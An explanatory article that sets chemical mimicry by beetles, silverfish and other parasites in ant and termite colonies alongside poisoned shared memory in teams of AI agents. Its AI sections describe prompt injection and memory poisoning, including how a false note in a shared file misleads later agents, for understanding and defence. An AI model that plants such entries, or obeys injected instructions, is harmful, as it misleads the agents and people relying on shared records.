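# Chemical mimicry in ant and termite colonies as a precedent for poisoned shared memory among AI agents

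## How do insect colonies and teams of AI agents share information?

Ants and termites recognise members of their colony by smell and coordinate much of their work through chemicals they leave on the ground and in the nest. Some fungi, spiders and insects, including parasitic ants, use chemical mimicry to exploit this. They resemble the host colony's odour and live off its labour or stores, and biologists call them social parasites. Teams of AI agents, programs that run on large language models, also depend on shared information, such as notes, files and database entries that one agent writes and others read later. An attacker can steer the agents' later work by adding a false entry to these records, an attack that security researchers call memory poisoning. In both cases, one forged chemical signal or record can mislead many insects or agents because they all rely on it.

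### The colony odour

Ants and termites recognise one another by their cuticular hydrocarbons, waxy compounds on the body surface that also keep the insect from drying out. Palma-Onetto, Cabrera-Riquelme and Ahmad (2026), in *Comparative Patterns of Cuticular Hydrocarbon Diversity in Termites*, reviewed 28 studies and found that the workers, soldiers and reproductives of a termite species usually carry the same broad classes of these compounds in different amounts. Colonies differ in much the same way. *Genomic Architecture of Nestmate Recognition Cues in the Desert Ant* reports that the mixture of hydrocarbons varies between insect species, while members of one species differ mainly in the proportions. An insect from another colony of the same species therefore has roughly the same compounds as a nestmate in slightly different proportions, and telling the two apart is a matter of degree.

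Each ant makes its own hydrocarbons, and the members of a colony mix them into a shared colony odour. Lenoir, D'Ettorre and colleagues (2001), in *Chemical Ecology and Social Parasitism in Ants*, explain that ants store the compounds in a gland in the head and pass them on by feeding one another mouth to mouth, grooming or touching. Soroker and colleagues followed radioactive compounds through groups of the desert ant *Cataglyphis niger* and confirmed that individuals take on a uniform odour. The blend changes over time and with the season. Some species mix their hydrocarbons less thoroughly. Workers of *Pachycondyla apicalis* do not feed one another by mouth and groom little, and Lenoir and colleagues suspect that such ants recognise their nestmates by individual odours.

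A young ant has very little odour at first. *Manica rubida* workers carry about 0.15 micrograms of hydrocarbons per milligram of body weight five hours after they emerge, twice that after two days, and about 0.6 micrograms after a month. Foreign colonies accept newly emerged ants more readily than week-old ones, probably because the younger ants have so little odour. During this early period, the young ant absorbs the odour of the colony around it and then learns it.

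### How a worker checks a stranger

A young ant learns a template, an internal standard with which it compares the odour of whatever it meets. The check is quick. *Cuticular hydrocarbon reception by sensory neurons in basiconic sensilla* describes an ant touching another with its antennae and then behaving peacefully or aggressively. Artificial colonies provide good evidence that ants learn the template. When researchers kept *Manica rubida* with a second species, *Formica selysi*, the ants picked up some of each other's compounds and lived together without fighting, although neither species would have met that mixed odour in a normal nest.

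In *Oxidizing pollutants can disrupt nestmate recognition in ants*, Jiang, Bhat and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of an ant's odour on how its nestmates treat it. They kept four harvester ant nestmates in a box for four days, took one out, exposed it to ozone or ordinary air for two hours, and put it back. When the ozone was at 100 parts per billion or more, the other ants head-butted, bit and threatened the returning ant. The ozone had destroyed some of its alkenes, the hydrocarbons with a double bond, but left the rest of its odour unchanged. The same treatment caused aggression between nestmates in five of the six species studied. The exception was the clonal raider ant, which shows little aggression between colonies anyway.

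Foreign ants still drew far more aggression than ozone-treated nestmates, which is consistent with most of the odour having survived. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that ozone may have changed the ants' behaviour in other ways. Even so, living with its nestmates for four days did not protect a genuine colony member from aggression once its odour was damaged. *Experimental modulation of external microbiome affects nestmate recognition in harvester ants* cites a reverse experiment, in which applying hydrocarbons from the storage gland to one live ant changed how another ant treated it.

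The template can also change. Bey, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile*, exposed leaf-cutting ants to foreign odour for three days and then timed how long they held their jaws open at it, a sign of threat. The median time fell from half a second to zero for the odour of another species. For the odour of a foreign colony of their own species, the result varied with the ants' home colony, and the overall effect was unclear. Gene activity in the ants' antennae also changed. Two colonies differed in the activity of 52 of 435 odour-receptor genes before exposure, but in only six or seven after both had lived with the same foreign odour. Biologists still disagree on whether the template is stored in the brain or partly in the antennae, but in either case an odour that persists long enough can become part of it.

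A host may notice a guest without attacking it, so attacks are an imperfect measure of recognition. The study *Us, them, and the others* found that dampwood termites recoiled from strangers and inspected them more than they did nestmates, but were no more aggressive toward them and groomed both equally.

### Trails and other marks that coordinate work

Workers must recognise nestmates and also find out what needs doing. For the second task, colonies rely heavily on stigmergy, which is coordination through marks left in a shared environment. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* traces the term to the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who introduced it in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest together although each seems to work alone. When one termite changes the structure, the change prompts the next action, by the same termite or any other that comes past.

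A fire-ant scout that has found food lays a trail of pheromone, a chemical that carries a message to members of its own species, and the trail draws other workers out. In Argentine ants, *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains, many ants deposit droplets as they explore, and the first network of trails contains many redundant routes. Because the pheromone evaporates and longer routes take more time to walk, those routes get fewer fresh droplets and fade first, so the colony ends up on the short ones without any ant having to compare them. Termite workers, which are blind, rely on trails even more. They may also remember them. In *Revisiting absent trails*, Ohzawa and Gunji (2026) removed an artificial trail and found that termites made more excursions towards where it had been, though they did not go straight back to the exact spot.

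Some of these marks involve no special chemical. Grassé's termites were long the textbook example of builders mixing a "cement pheromone" into their soil pellets. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, consider the evidence for this pheromone weak. When they gave termites pellets without any pheromone, the insects still dropped them in consistent places, where the surface curved most sharply or the damp clay ended. Water evaporates fastest in those places, so the shape of the unfinished structure was enough to guide the builders.

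Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe an experiment on a solitary mud wasp that shows what can go wrong. The wasp builds a funnel over its nest hole in five fixed stages, and the result of each stage triggers the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a complete second funnel on top of the first. A round hole normally triggers stage one, and the wasp responded to this one regardless of what had made it.

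### Identity marks and action marks

Workers compare an identity mark, such as the colony odour, with a template to tell which group its bearer belongs to. An action mark, such as a trail or a half-built pillar, prompts or guides work. Forging an identity mark gets a parasite tolerated, whereas forging an action mark gets the hosts to do something or go somewhere, and the forger may not need to be tolerated.

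Biologists also distinguish signals from cues. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes a signal as something a sender emits to inform a receiver, and a cue as a by-product that others happen to use. A trail pheromone is a signal, whereas an ant's greasy footprint is a cue, even though it may guide other ants just as a trail does.

Footprints also suggest that the same substance can serve as an identity mark or an action mark, depending on how the receiver uses it. Hunt, Franks and Baddeley (2020), in *The Bayesian superorganism*, analysed the paths of 36 rock ants that had each explored an empty arena alone for 45 minutes. For half of the ants, the experimenters cleaned the floor between ants. When they left the floor uncleaned, later ants avoided ground that their nestmates had already covered, and the colony surveyed the space more efficiently.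 Hunt and colleagues could not tell whether the ants were detecting a pheromone or hydrocarbon footprints, but they cite other work which found that ants can tell colonies apart by such footprints. The hydrocarbons that help to identify an ant may therefore also help to determine where the next ant walks when they are left on the floor.

### What an AI agent is, and why it needs memory

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. An agent runs such a model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and some background, and the model replies with a next step, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The software carries out that step, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. In each call, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text it is given. The amount of text it can take in at once, called its context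 window, is limited, and the model ordinarily retains nothing after the call ends.

Anything the agent will need tomorrow therefore has to be stored outside the model. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, uses the term for information that outlasts a single model call and that the agent can retrieve later. Much of this information is condensed from longer material. When a long session no longer fits in the model's context window, the software replaces older text with a summary. According to the guide, a mistaken conclusion can survive in the summary after the evidence for it has been removed.

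*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes three ways to organize memory in a team of agents: each agent keeps a private store, all agents use one central store, or agents keep their own experiences private and share what they have learned about how to do the work. Shared memory means any store that several agents read and write.

The simplest way for AI agents to share information is a message pool, where they post what they have done or found and pick up posts that concern them. In a system called Memory Sharing, the posts are pairs of questions and answers. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports that a language model screens each pair before it enters the pool. Shared files are just as simple. Many coding agents start by reading a text file of project conventions, and some add their own notes. Larger collections are better suited to a searchable store, in which software turns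 each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and a query retrieves the entries with the closest numbers. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, describes this as a common design for shared memory. An entry close in meaning to the query may still be false, irrelevant or out of date, so an agent can retrieve exactly what was stored and still act on bad information.

The blackboard, a database shared by separate modules of a program, is older than language models. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues described it in 1980 in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Their program, built at Carnegie Mellon University, interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences correctly using a 1,000-word vocabulary. Its modules classified sounds, recognised words or parsed phrases, and any of them could post a hypothesis on the blackboard or modify an existing one. A new hypothesis could then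 set another module to work, which is in effect stigmergy. Each hypothesis carried a credibility rating that rose when other hypotheses agreed with it. The designers had built all the modules themselves, so the rating only had to handle errors from noisy speech and faulty judgement, not deliberate deception.

Current systems vary widely in how much they record about an entry's provenance, or origin. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs in which every entry permanently carries the name of the agent that wrote it, the resources that agent used and the time. It places Memory Sharing, where all agents contribute freely, at the other end of the range. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) lists rules for who may read or change an entry as one of the field's gaps, and calls consistency between agents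 the field's most pressing open problem.

Old entries in shared memory also cause problems. They stay in a database until someone or something removes them, whereas an ant trail disappears unless ants keep renewing it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit and colleagues (2026) list persistent contradictions and lost provenance among four basic failures of shared memory. When they tested their own live service, they found that the duplicate filter could reject a correction before the system retired the entry it contradicted.

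### One note, from writing to reading

Suppose three agents maintain an online shop's software and share a notes file. On Monday, the first agent reads in a delivery company's manual that the company's computers accept at most 100 requests a minute. It adds a one-line note about this limit to the file. The manual then drops out of the agent's context.

On Tuesday the second agent starts work on the ordering system. The software loads the notes file into the agent's context next to the shop owner's task, and the model receives both as text. The agent has never seen the manual, but the note is clear and relevant, so it writes code that sends no more than 100 requests a minute. On Wednesday the third agent reviews that code, reads the same file and finds that the two match. This does little to confirm the limit, because the second agent took the number from the note.

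The line in the file works as an action mark because it changes what the next agent does. If the file also records that the first agent wrote the line on Monday after reading the manual, that record works as an identity mark. Its reliability depends on who controls it. In a plain text file, any agent that can write a note can write any name beside it. Faking an entry's author is harder in a store that attaches the author's name automatically and lets no agent alter it. A correctly attributed entry could still contain a wrong number if the manual was wrong or the first agent misread it.

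### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent follows them. It is possible because the model receives both the owner's request and the contents of a web page as text. Memory poisoning means placing false or malicious content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later behaviour. Prompt injection can cause memory poisoning when hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to save a false note, but a poisoned entry need not contain any instruction. In the shop, a wrong request limit would be enough, and it would still be in the file long after the agent had closed the page it came from. AAIF advises that untrusted content should not become trusted simply because an agent stored it.

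If a colony cannot tell a forged mark from a real one, agents that trust a shared store may or may not have the same weakness, depending partly on what tests they can perform. A forgery is strictly indistinguishable if no test available to the receiver separates it from the honest version better than chance. An ant at the nest entrance has only its antennae, its template and perhaps a second or two, whereas the shop's second agent could have opened the manual.

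## How do parasites come to smell like the colony they enter?

A parasite can make its host's hydrocarbons itself, pick them up from the hosts by contact, or carry so few that the hosts find little to react to. Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22*, worked out the different methods used by two small rove beetles that live with the same Californian ant. The host, the velvety tree ant, lives in colonies of about a million workers and is highly aggressive towards other animals. *Sceptobius lativentris* lives inside the nest, where workers feed it mouth to mouth and it eats the ants' eggs and larvae. *Platyusa sonomae* keeps mostly to the nest entrances and trails and eats adult workers. The beetles began living with ants independently. Their last common ancestor lived about 89 million years ago and probably had no association with ants.

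### Measuring the resemblance

To compare odours, chemists wash an insect in a solvent, separate the dissolved compounds and work out what percentage of the blend each one makes up. Naragon and colleagues then calculated the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity between blends. This measure adds up the differences between two profiles, compound by compound, and divides the sum by the combined total of both profiles:

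BC = Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the amounts of compound i in the two profiles. Identical profiles score 0, and profiles with no compound in common score 1. Suppose a colony's average odour consists of three compounds at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and a beetle carries the same three at 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The differences of 10, 10 and 0 add up to 20, and the two profiles together add up to 200, so the dissimilarity is 20/200, or 0.10. This means a tenth of the beetle's blend would have to change for it to match the colony's.

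The team measured how far each beetle was from the average worker of its colony, and compared this with how far individual workers were from the same average. *Sceptobius* beetles were no further from it than the ants were. That result alone would not prove a match, because the score measures the size of a difference but not its direction. In the example, a beetle with 60, 20 and 20 per cent also scores 0.10 against the colony average, but it scores 0.20 against the first beetle. The team therefore also mapped the dissimilarities between all the insects, and *Sceptobius* clustered tightly with the ants. *Platyusa* fell outside the ants' cluster, although it was closer to them than free-living relatives were. It carries a few alkenes that the ants lack, and some of the shared compounds in different proportions.

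The measure gives equal weight to a percentage point of any compound, but ants may be more sensitive to some compounds than to others. A score near zero is therefore good evidence of chemical similarity but weaker evidence of what a worker perceives.

### Making the host's compounds

Insects make hydrocarbons in specialised cells in the abdomen. Enzymes assemble a fatty acid, lengthen its carbon chain and convert it to an aldehyde. The enzyme CYP4G then removes the oxygen-bearing end of the molecule, leaving an alkane, or an alkene if another enzyme has put a double bond in the chain. To copy a host's smell this way, a parasite needs enzymes that produce the right chains in roughly the right proportions.

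*Platyusa* has all the enzymes needed to make hydrocarbons. To test whether its own hydrocarbons come from them, Naragon and colleagues first compared carbon isotopes in the beetles and ants. Carbon has a common form and a rarer, slightly heavier one, and their ratio in an animal varies with its diet. If a beetle and an ant from one colony carry the same hydrocarbon with different ratios, each has made its own. The team pooled 20 beetles and 20 ants for each measurement. The ratios differed by about five parts per thousand in all three compounds that the instrument could separate well enough.

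The other tests supported this conclusion. *Platyusa* raised in the laboratory without ants, on dead fruit flies, had much the same hydrocarbon profile as wild beetles, though some proportions differed. When the team injected beetles with double-stranded RNA that suppresses the CYP4G gene, the levels of all their hydrocarbons fell.

*Platyusa* makes its own ant-like odour, which does not exactly match that of any particular colony. In 24-hour recordings, the beetle spent less than 5 per cent of its time touching an ant. When ants inspected it, it offered them a secretion from the tip of its abdomen that seems to pacify or distract them. Naragon and colleagues did not test whether the odour helps the beetle, so the case for mimicry rests on the resemblance.

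Some termite guests make a much closer copy of their host's scent. *Chemical Mimicry as an Integrating Mechanism* (Howard, McDaniel and Blomquist, 1980) reported that the rove beetle *Trichopsenius frosti* has the same hydrocarbons as its host termite, *Reticulitermes flavipes*, and synthesises them itself. *Chemical Mimicry as an Integrating Mechanism for Three Termitophiles Associated with Reticulitermes* (Howard, McDaniel and Blomquist, 1982) examined three beetles that live with a related termite, *R. virginicus*, and found that every hydrocarbon peak in the termite's profile had a counterpart in each of the beetles.

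One of these beetles, *Xenistusa hexagonalis*, often grooms termites and is groomed by them, so it could have picked up its odour that way. To test this, the researchers incubated tissue from the beetles' body surface with radioactive acetate, a raw material for fatty acids. Within two hours the tissue had built some of the radioactive carbon into hydrocarbons. Of the radioactive carbon in those hydrocarbons, about 88 per cent was in alkanes, 10 per cent in alkenes and 2 per cent in compounds with two double bonds. These proportions are close to those in the beetle's own odour. The tissue can evidently make these compounds without termites, though a living beetle might still add to them by grooming.

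A fixed recipe may work here because the hosts do not discriminate much between colonies of their own species. Howard and colleagues mention a few transfers between laboratory colonies, five of each kind. Termites killed *Trichopsenius* beetles that came from the other *Reticulitermes* species, but the researchers could move beetles freely between colonies of the same host species. They could also move termites between colonies of one species without causing fights. In such a host, a parasite needs to match the odour of the species but not that of a particular colony.

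### Taking the odour from the ants

*Sceptobius* gave the opposite result in the isotope test. For all five compounds that Naragon and colleagues could measure, the beetles' carbon isotope ratios overlapped with the ants', so their hydrocarbons probably came from the same source. The ants are the likely source because they outnumber *Sceptobius* in a nest by a hundred or a thousand to one.

In the recordings, *Sceptobius* spent more than 30 per cent of its time in contact with an ant. It gets the ant's hydrocarbons by climbing onto its back, holding its antennae in its jaws, and scraping its feet over the ant's body and then over its own. The beetle's feet have dense bristles that free-living relatives lack. To confirm the transfer, the team coated ants with hydrocarbons containing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and housed them with beetles for a day. A significant amount of the deuterium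 ended up on *Sceptobius*, but hardly any reached *Platyusa* or *Dalotia coriaria*, a free-living rove beetle.

A chemist with a mass spectrometer can distinguish *Platyusa*'s copy of the ants' compounds from the original. The same test fails on *Sceptobius* because the compounds on its surface come from the ants themselves.

For this to work, the beetle must keep its own hydrocarbons out of the mixture. *Sceptobius* still has a complete, intact set of genes for making them, and it uses them early in life. Females lay their eggs in damp soil at the nest entrance. The larvae develop without feeding, and about two weeks later the adults emerge and start looking for an ant to groom. A newly emerged beetle has its own blend of 31 compounds, almost all of which also occur in the ants. The total amount is about a tenth of what it will later collect. Over the next three days, the activity of its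 CYP4G gene drops to about 30 per cent of its starting level, then falls almost to nothing. Genes for earlier steps in hydrocarbon production shut down as well. By the time the beetle lives in the nest, it carries the ants' full blend of 73 components.

The team estimated what would happen without this shutdown by numerically adding the young beetle's blend to the profiles of beetles from inside the nest. Most of the combined profiles fell outside the ants' range. In a similar test with live beetles, the team kept *Sceptobius* for two hours in a vial with seven or eight *Platyusa*, whose hydrocarbons rubbed off on them and shifted their profiles about as far as the calculation had. When each beetle then met three ants from its own colony, the ants attacked it repeatedly.

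This is good evidence that extra compounds are dangerous for *Sceptobius*, but it tests the shutdown only indirectly, because the added compounds came from another species. The comparison beetles had spent their two hours in empty vials, so some other substance from *Platyusa* may have contributed to the attacks.

### Why *Sceptobius* cannot live alone

An adult *Sceptobius* gets both its odour and its waterproofing from the ants. Beetles kept away from ants died within 12 to 72 hours, even in humid containers, while those kept with ants in the same conditions survived long term. The isolated beetles had almost no hydrocarbons left when they died, and they had not started making their own again.

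The team suppressed CYP4G in free-living *Dalotia* to test whether losing hydrocarbons is enough to kill a beetle. In dry air, half of the treated beetles died within about 5 hours, compared with about 28 hours for beetles given a control injection. A thin coat of ant hydrocarbons moderately extended the treated beetles' survival. *Sceptobius* taken straight from the ants did little better than the treated *Dalotia*, with half dead within 12 hours. Damper air roughly doubled its survival, and extra ant hydrocarbons also helped somewhat. Drying out therefore explains much of *Sceptobius*'s dependence on ants.

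According to Naragon and colleagues, *Sceptobius*'s dependence on ant hydrocarbons is also very hard to reverse through evolution. A beetle that went back to making its own hydrocarbons would smell wrong to the ants, and one that lost its attraction to ants would dry out. To live freely again, a beetle would have to change in both ways at once, which is unlikely. *Platyusa* doesn't have this problem because its own hydrocarbons would protect it anywhere.

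How *Sceptobius* lost its own hydrocarbon production is more speculative. A third beetle that lives with the same ant, *Liometoxenus newtonarum*, crawls under workers and rubs its back against them, but still appears to make some hydrocarbons itself. Naragon and colleagues suggest that the ancestors of *Sceptobius* went through stages like *Platyusa* and *Liometoxenus*, and stopped making their own hydrocarbons only once the ants were supplying enough, though they acknowledge that nobody can recover the actual history.

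### Keeping up with one colony's odour

Fifteen years earlier, researchers had traced a hydrocarbon from ants to a guest. Von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues (2011), in *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies*, studied the silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila*, which steals food from a Malaysian army ant. The silverfish often rubs against its hosts, especially young workers, which are slower and less aggressive. The team coated 60 young workers with a deuterium-labelled hydrocarbon and kept them for three days with 100 unlabelled older workers, 21 silverfish and 10 woodlice that do not live with ants.

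At the end, the silverfish carried a median of 44.6 nanograms of the label per square millimetre of body surface, almost as much as the young workers still had (46.2). The older workers had 10.6, so the silverfish had picked up the label more effectively than the ants' own nestmates. The woodlice had essentially none, even though woodlice that the team coated directly held about 100 nanograms per square millimetre. The label had therefore spread through close contact and not simply through sharing a nest.

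The team also separated silverfish from their hosts. Silverfish living with ants had a median of 55 nanograms of hydrocarbons per square millimetre, compared with 11 for those isolated for six days and 14 for those isolated for nine. Ants seized 4 per cent of the silverfish that had stayed with their hosts, 26 per cent of those isolated for six days and 20 per cent of those isolated for nine. When the team returned some isolated silverfish to young workers for 24 hours before the test, they became chemically more like the ants again and met less aggression, which suggests that isolation had not simply weakened them or given them a new smell. Worker ants that had been alone for nine days still had their hydrocarbons, and their nestmates hardly ever attacked them.

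The label was an artificial compound chosen because it resembles the ants' own compounds, so Von Beeren and colleagues could not completely rule out that the silverfish make some hydrocarbons themselves and stop when they are alone. They consider this very unlikely, partly because every compound they found on 133 silverfish was also present on the ants. The isotope measurements on *Sceptobius* do not have this limitation because they trace the natural compounds.

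A parasite that keeps collecting hydrocarbons by rubbing against its hosts can also follow the colony's odour as it shifts, for instance with a new diet or nest material, which a parasite that synthesises an inherited mix is unlikely to manage. Von Beeren and colleagues think this may be why parasites only distantly related to their hosts more often acquire their odour than make it. Caterpillars of the butterfly *Phengaris rebeli* are an exception. They synthesise some of the hydrocarbons of ant larvae, and workers carry the caterpillars into the nest. A fixed imitation is enough because the odour of ant larvae is simpler than that of workers and seems not to differ between colonies.

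A close match to one colony is therefore only weak evidence that a guest gets its odour by contact. In *Blow fly larvae socially integrate termite nests through morphological and chemical mimicry*, Schär, Talavera and colleagues (2025) describe fly larvae of the genus *Rhyncomya* from termite nests in Morocco. The larva's rear end looks like a termite's head, and long projections resembling termite antennae surround its body. The termites groom the larvae, whose chemical profiles match those of the colony they live in. But the researchers found only five larvae, which is very few for judging how reliable the match is or how it arises.

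In *Chemical disguise of myrmecophilous cockroaches*, Nehring, Dani and colleagues (2016) analysed the odour of small cockroaches that live with two species of leaf-cutting ant in Panama. A statistical procedure using the odour profiles of both ants and cockroaches identified the home colony of 34 out of 39 insects for one ant species and 22 out of 27 for the other. All five errors in the second group were cockroaches, so they matched their colony's odour less closely than the ants did. Nehring and colleagues could not tell whether the cockroaches make the colony's odour or pick it up.

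### Carrying almost no odour

Lenoir and colleagues called the faint odour of newly emerged ants "chemical insignificance" and later extended the term to parasites. A faint odour protects an intruder if workers attack because they detect a foreign odour, rather than because the colony's own odour is missing.

*Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* (2020) collects varied examples from ants and wasps. Young queens of the slave-making ant *Polyergus rufescens* have virtually no hydrocarbons. Females of the parasitic wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis* have about a fifth as much hydrocarbon as their hosts when they invade a nest. The parasitic hornet *Vespa dybowskii* has plenty of hydrocarbons, but few of the methyl-branched ones that hornets use for recognition. These make up less than 1 per cent of its profile and 41 per cent of its host's.

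Comparing percentages can hide a shortage like the wasp's. If a host carries 50, 30 and 20 nanograms of three compounds and a parasite carries 10, 6 and 4, their percentages are identical and the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity between those percentages is 0. The dissimilarity between the amounts is 80/120, or 0.67. In a study that reported only the percentage-based figure, the parasite would look like a perfect mimic even though it carries a fifth as much of each compound as the host.

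Biologists have few measurements of how much hydrocarbon an intruder can carry without being detected. The ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* can detect a ten-thousandth of the hydrocarbons on one worker. But paper wasps reacted no more to a lure carrying a third of a wasp's surface extract than to one carrying only solvent, and became aggressive at two thirds. An intruder with a fifth of the normal amount might therefore go unnoticed by these wasps but be obvious to that ant.

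A parasite with few hydrocarbons also risks drying out. It may reduce this risk by carrying mainly straight-chain alkanes, which are the best waterproofing and seem to matter least for recognition. Many of the parasites in the collection have a higher proportion of these alkanes than their hosts do. But the total amount of hydrocarbons is a poor guide to water loss. Some desert ants have about a quarter as much as ants from damp northern forests, yet lose less water.

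Another possible explanation is that parasites have a normal amount of hydrocarbons for waterproofing and hosts have extra for recognition. *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* considers this less likely, because making hydrocarbons presumably takes a lot of resources and because this explanation does not easily account for a parasite with almost none.

Workers regularly attack invading *Polyergus* queens even though the queens have little odour, perhaps because the workers can see or feel them. Having little odour may be more useful as a temporary state, since a parasite with almost no odour of its own could take on the colony's more easily. *Sceptobius* similarly emerges with a small amount of its own hydrocarbons, stops making more and covers itself with those of the ants.

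### What to call these disguises

Biologists define the terms for these methods in conflicting ways. Some use "chemical mimicry" when the parasite synthesises its odour and "camouflage" when it takes the odour from the host. *Platyusa* would then be a mimic and *Sceptobius* would be camouflaged. Others follow a 1994 review by Dettner and Liepert, which defines the terms regardless of where the compounds come from. In that review, a mimic resembles something that interests the host, such as a nestmate, while a camouflaged animal resembles the background or something uninteresting. Both beetles would be mimics under this definition.

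Von Beeren (2011), in *Social integration of macroparasites in ant societies*, compared the terms used in 12 reviews and found both systems in use. In a chapter written with Sebastian Pohl and Volker Witte, he proposed dropping the term "camouflage" and calling mimicry "innate" when the parasite makes the compounds itself and "acquired" when it collects them.

"Insignificance" is also disputed, because some authors use it only for animals with no detectable odour and others include those with a faint one. Von Beeren preferred "chemical hiding" for animals that the host cannot detect. Under that scheme, a parasite that workers mistook for a newly emerged ant would count as a mimic, however faint its odour. *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* objects to the term "chemical hiding" because an animal can also hide by resembling something else. It keeps "insignificance" for parasites that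 have no hydrocarbons, too few to detect, or only kinds that the host ignores.

Von Beeren's categories depend on what the host perceives, but chemists measure the compounds the parasite carries. They cannot tell from those compounds alone whether a worker failed to notice the parasite or mistook it for a nestmate.

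## Can the hosts tell parasites from nestmates?

Some hosts attack a guest more when its odour matches theirs less closely, so they can evidently detect the difference. Yet other guests match poorly and live in the colony unharmed. A worker that leaves a guest alone may not have detected it, may have mistaken it for a nestmate, or may have recognised it but had nothing to gain by fighting. Biologists have tried to distinguish these possibilities by altering a guest's odour, presenting the odour without the animal, and comparing colonies with and without a parasite.

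### Guests that lose their match

The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* loses most of the hydrocarbons it gets from its army-ant hosts when it is away from them, and the ants seize it more often when it returns. Von Beeren and colleagues put each silverfish among 200 raiding workers, which are more aggressive than other workers, and recorded up to 50 encounters. For one colony, they then measured the hydrocarbons on the same silverfish. Those isolated for nine days carried about a sixth as much as those that had stayed with the ants. Workers chased and snapped at the isolated silverfish more and spent longer inspecting them with their antennae.

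These results fit poorly with the idea that a faint odour hides an intruder. The isolated silverfish had little hydrocarbon and no detectable new compounds, yet the ants attacked them more. Isolation had also changed the proportions of the compounds and removed some altogether, and the team could not tell which of these changes the ants noticed. The isolated silverfish also ran from the ants more often, which could equally have provoked the attacks or resulted from them.

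*Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts* (von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues, 2021) reports that workers of the same ant did not attack *Sicariomorpha maschwitzi*, a spider that lives with them, even when experimenters reduced its resemblance to the ants. A poor match therefore leads this host species to attack one guest but not another.

### Army-ant guests with good and poor matches

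Two studies of army ants in Costa Rica compared many guests without altering their odour. The earlier one, *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles* by von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2018), used a single colony of *Eciton burchellii*. The team tested 46 ant-shaped beetles, 14 *Tetradonia* beetles of ordinary shape and 10 workers of another army ant species, placing them one at a time among about 100 host workers and watching each for a minute.

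With one exception, a statistical procedure could not separate the odour of the ant-shaped beetles from that of the colony's larvae and its small and medium-sized workers. *Tetradonia* carried the same compounds as the ants, but in smaller amounts and noticeably different proportions. The workers attacked neither kind of beetle, but they attacked the foreign ants about six times a minute.

*Tetradonia* mostly hid, and averaged only 3.5 contacts a minute, compared with 37 for the ant-shaped beetles and 23 for the foreign ants. Hiding probably does not fully explain why they escaped attack, though. Workers attacked the foreign ants in roughly one contact out of four. At that rate, they would have attacked the 14 *Tetradonia* about a dozen times in their 50 or so contacts, but they never did. Von Beeren and colleagues did occasionally see workers attack *Tetradonia* at other times.

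The 2021 study was much larger, covering 314 guests of 29 species that lived with six species of army ant. The researchers watched most of the guests for three minutes each among 300 to 400 workers from their own colony, then measured the odour and dry weight of the same animals. They scored odour similarity from 0 to 100 by inverting the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity, so a dissimilarity of 0.10 becomes a similarity of 90.

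Only about 5 per cent of 18,036 contacts were aggressive, and no guest died. Across all the guests, the odour match had no detectable effect on how often the ants attacked. Body size had a clear one. Ants attacked 5 of the 55 guests that weighed less than 0.3 milligrams, and 40 of the 51 that weighed more than 3 milligrams. A few of the species show how little the odour match alone predicts:

| Guest | Average odour similarity to colony | Average dry weight (mg) | Average share of contacts that were aggressive |
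|---|---|---|---|
| *Ecitophya simulans*, ant-shaped beetle | 94 | 1.33 | 0% |
| *Vatesus* cf. *clypeatus* sp. 2, adult beetle | 91 | 4.39 | 19% |
| *Vatesus* cf. *clypeatus* sp. 2, larva | 54 | 1.76 | 1% |
| *Ecituncula tarsalis*, fly | 52 | 0.03 | 0% |
| *Tetradonia laticeps*, beetle | 38 | 0.48 | 23% |
| *Myrmedonota* sp. 1, beetle | 37 | 0.15 | 0% |

Most surprisingly, *Vatesus* adults smell much more like the ants than the larvae do, yet the ants attack the adults far more. Adults are larger and dart away when an ant touches them, as prey would. The larvae carry very little hydrocarbon and have long bristles, either of which may protect them.

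Odour did seem to matter within some groups. Hosts attacked beetles with the ordinary rove-beetle shape, such as *Tetradonia*, less often when the beetles' odour matched their own more closely, but they attacked guests with armoured or drop-shaped bodies more often when the match was closer. Von Beeren and colleagues have no good explanation for the second result. They also point out that most guests of a given shape are close relatives, so the effect of shape could come from something else the relatives share.

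These comparisons are weaker evidence about odour than the silverfish experiment, which changed the odour of one species without changing its size or shape. The army-ant guests differed in odour, size and shape at once. They had also already got into a colony, so the sample leaves out any animals that died because they smelled wrong. The 2021 study does show that the best chemical mimic is not always the safest guest.

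Workers groomed some guests but also attacked them. *Euxenister* beetles had an average similarity score of 80 or more, yet in a three-minute trial workers groomed them about nine times and attacked them about five times. The ants clearly noticed these beetles, but different workers, or the same workers at different moments, treated them in opposite ways.

### Caterpillars that smell wrong

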